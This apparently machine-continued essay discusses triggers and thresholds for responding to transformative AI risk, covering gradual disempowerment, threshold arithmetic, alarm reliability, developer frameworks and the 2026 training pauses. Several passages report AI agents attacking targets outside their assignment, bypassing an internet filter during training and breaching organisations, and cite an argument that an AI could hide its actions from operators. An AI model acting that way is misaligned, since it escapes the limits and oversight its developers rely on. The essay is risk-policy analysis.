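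Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts doubts that people need an alarm. She describes a rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm was also ringing, and people in groups still stayed in their seats. She also lists dangers that people acted on even though no single event had convinced everyone. A few biologists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and despite opposition from colleagues, their concern led to the Asilomar conference. The United States restricted CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, after a 1976 scientific report backed a theory that a smaller group had already been investigating. In her account, one person mentions the smoke, another agrees, and each makes it less embarrassing for the next person to speak up. She adds that groups may sometimes be right to stay calmer than individuals, because they have more evidence between them.

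Her examples are convincing, but the process can be slow. Chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited the gases, in 1987. A response that takes thirteen years would be fast enough if transformative AI arrives in 2045 but much too slow if it arrives in 2029.

Grace also points out that fire alarms are made by people. Somebody decided beforehand how much smoke should set one off and what people should do when it rings. A person who writes such a rule years ahead doesn't look frightened, and neither do the people who later follow it. Yudkowsky would probably accept this, since he thought anyone who advises waiting should have a schedule of what to start and when.

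### Losing influence in small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future without any event that makes the loss obvious. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages needs citizens who are healthy and educated enough to earn those wages. If AI did the work and its owners paid the taxes, the government would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

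Each step would make sense to the person who took it. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to a faster rival that didn't. The rival could then spend its profits on lobbying for laws that let it replace more people. Culture might change in a similar way. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that cultures have until now had to keep people alive and productive, and that this limit would disappear if nobody needed human labour. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, singles out this point for praise.

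In the milder outcome, people stay rich but make fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Output could grow quickly in both. No AI would have to rebel, and the loss might never show up as a break in any trend. For example, if people lost 5% of their remaining influence every year, they would have about half left after 14 years and a tenth after 45.

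In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that every feedback in them makes matters worse, whereas real societies also produce protest movements, political conflict and reversals. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies' growing wealth would help them shape both policy and public opinion. Jedlička's objection still has some support, since local opposition has already stopped some American data-centre projects, although the industry's spending kept rising.

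Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank. He calls this a social singularity. If he is right, someone who watches only what AI can do may miss the most important change.

Another objection is that people could keep their influence without working, by owning shares in AI companies or taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off, but doubt that it would keep them in charge. The evidence from countries that depend on oil income is mixed. Norway shares its oil income through a democratic state, but it was a democracy before it found oil. That suggests arrangements for sharing AI's profits should be in place before governments stop depending on taxes on wages, which is a reason to set triggers early. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody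 yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

### Designing a trigger

1. Choose an indicator that moves before the harm. Mass unemployment is a bad trigger for building a benefits system that takes three years to set up.
2. Fix the threshold and the action together, in writing. "If AI becomes dangerous, we will respond" fixes neither.
3. Name who decides whether the condition holds, and give them a deadline. The decision should not belong to someone who loses money if the answer is yes. If they miss the deadline, the action should start anyway.
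4. Set the reporting interval, which should be short compared with the speed of the change.
5. Say what would reverse the action. An emergency rule might lapse after a year unless new tests still find the danger, for example.

The choice of indicator depends on whether weaker systems do smaller amounts of damage first. Paul Christiano had argued that slightly weaker AI would already be transforming the world before the most powerful systems existed. In a 2021 debate with him, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that smooth progress can still have sudden effects. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide all of them before it acts. Waiting for a small disaster is therefore risky. It is safer to test for the ability itself, using tests that are hard for a system to fail on purpose.

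The threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the response:

threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^((lead time + reporting interval) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do software tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours. Suppose also that the response takes eight months and that the length of task AI can do doubles every four months. A system might pass the threshold the day after a report, so the calculation includes the whole interval until the next report.

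| Reports | Largest change that one report can miss | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8 times | 5 hours |
| Every six months | 2.8 times | 14 hours |
| Every three months | 1.7 times | 24 hours |
| Monthly | 1.2 times | 34 hours |

With yearly reports, the government has to set the trigger at five-hour tasks, a level Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed in November 2025 at a 50% success rate. With monthly reports, it could wait until AI could do tasks almost seven times as long. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

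### How much to believe an alarm

Even a fairly good alarm will often be wrong if the danger is rare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. A test flags 80% of the models that can do this, and wrongly flags 20% of those that can't. If the test flags the model, the probability that it is dangerous becomes:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

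Out of 100 such models, the test would flag eight of the ten dangerous ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. So an official who treated every flag as proof of danger would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A clean result is more informative, since it lowers the probability that a model is dangerous to under 3%.

A 31% probability that the model is dangerous can still justify action. If a delay costs $10 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage, it is worthwhile at any probability above 20%. Abandoning the model at a cost of $30 billion to prevent the same damage would require a probability above 60%. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability would rise from 31% to 64%. The government could therefore plan to delay the release if one test flags the model and abandon the model if both do.

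Frequent testing makes false alarms more common. If each monthly test has an independent 20% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Evaluators should therefore follow the first alarm quickly with a different kind of test, since repeating the same one may produce the same error.

### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of conditions that should each make planners reconsider the assumption that transformative AI is decades away. One is that AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. The other is that AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

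Whether AI has met the first condition depends on how reliable it has to be. Two working weeks are 80 hours. In March 2026, the best system had a time horizon of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate. If that doubled every four months, it would reach 80 hours around the end of December. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only about three hours in September, and at the same pace it would reach 80 hours in April 2028. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real projects. In late 2026, this trigger was therefore close if a 50% success rate is enough, but well over a year away if 80% is required.

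The second condition is even more ambiguous because "substantially automated" has no agreed measure. At Anthropic, AI has passed 50% if writing the code counts as automation, but in August it was only about halfway to that mark if AI must lead the work to count.

Neither trigger commits anyone to a particular policy. Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that the tests' designers expected to last for years, without causing a dramatic change in policy. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

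This is a good argument against automatic responses that are expensive or hard to undo, but a much weaker one against an automatic review. If a rule requires ministers to publish a decision within 60 days, they can still choose to do nothing, but they have to explain why. Past milestones may also have changed little only because nobody had attached an action to them.

Readings of the review's indicators can go out of date within months. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath and limited in its ability to carry out complex operations with security implications. By September, AI had reached the top of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

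### OpenAI's Critical level

AI developers have set triggers for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. A model with High abilities needs strong safeguards before release, and one with Critical abilities also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

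OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. The step from High to Critical took about seven months, so a company that reviewed its models once a year could have had no review between the two.

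OpenAI had crossed its threshold and added restrictions, but it still began releasing the model on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers can use the full abilities. Much now depends on those restrictions. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

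### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI also stopped some of its training, but accidents seem to have played at least as large a part as thresholds. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It announced this on 18 August, while it was also strengthening its controls for Astra. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

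In July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent got past an internet filter during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that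 OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI has ended its August pause. The company said it would end the September pause only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, and no restart had been reported by early October. These pauses show that a leading company can stop quickly when it wants to. They are weaker evidence that it would stop before an accident, or for long enough for lawmakers to respond. OpenAI's own confidence is also a poor condition for ending a pause, because outsiders can't check it. OpenAI could instead have named a test that the new safeguards must pass and an outside organisation to run it.

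### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic had gone further than most developers by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

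The change is defensible because less careful rivals can overtake a company that pauses alone. But the new policy no longer requires a pause when the race is close, which is when the danger of cutting corners is greatest. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether its lead was significant. Its partial pause in August shows that it may still stop voluntarily, but that is much less reassuring to an official who had planned around the pledge.

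Developers can have good reasons to change a threshold. A test may turn out to have faulty questions, or a danger may prove easier to prevent than they expected. But a developer close to a threshold also has a commercial reason to find fault with it. A fair rule would let developers tighten a threshold at once but loosen it only after several months' notice and outside approval. Developers should also publish results under both the old and new rules, as METR did when it changed its tasks, so that readers can tell progress from a change in measurement.

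Keeping the wording unchanged does not remove the company's discretion. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That judgement may well be correct, but the company that made it would have borne the consequences of the opposite one.

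### The EU's computing threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold.

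This trigger sets a clear number and carries legal duties, but it can't serve as a warning of a new danger because developers crossed it years ago. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth from GPT-4, the largest run in September 2026 would have used about 250 times the threshold.

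The duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the Commission could fine developers of these models from August 2026. The threshold is therefore useful for deciding which companies must test their models, but it is little help in identifying which of those models are dangerous.

### Signs that only the developers can see

AI's share of AI research may be the most important early sign of an explosion, but only the developers can measure it directly. Sarma and colleagues want them to agree on standard measures, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. Each company has a reason not to report its share. If it reports that AI does 51% of its research and its rivals report nothing, it alone may attract regulators and bad publicity. A voluntary agreement could help if all the leading companies joined. A law could go further by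 requiring them all to report the same measure and letting inspectors check their records.

Until then, outsiders have to rely on weaker signs. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a forum post from early 2025, lists some that the public can observe. They include growing spending on data centres, AI agents that people trust with longer and messier tasks, and at least one fundamental advance a year, preferably one that lets AI keep learning after training. According to the post, if AGI were only a few years away, many of these signs should show major progress in 2025, and more or less all of them should in 2026.

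By late 2026, spending had risen about as fast as the post required, and AI had become far better at mathematics than the post had predicted. But Nick Bostrom still considered continual learning missing, and the agents' break-ins gave reason to doubt that they could be trusted with open-ended work. An analyst who had adopted the list as a trigger would have had good reason to move her forecasts earlier, but not to conclude that nearly every condition had been met. She would also have learned late of any advance that a company kept in-house.
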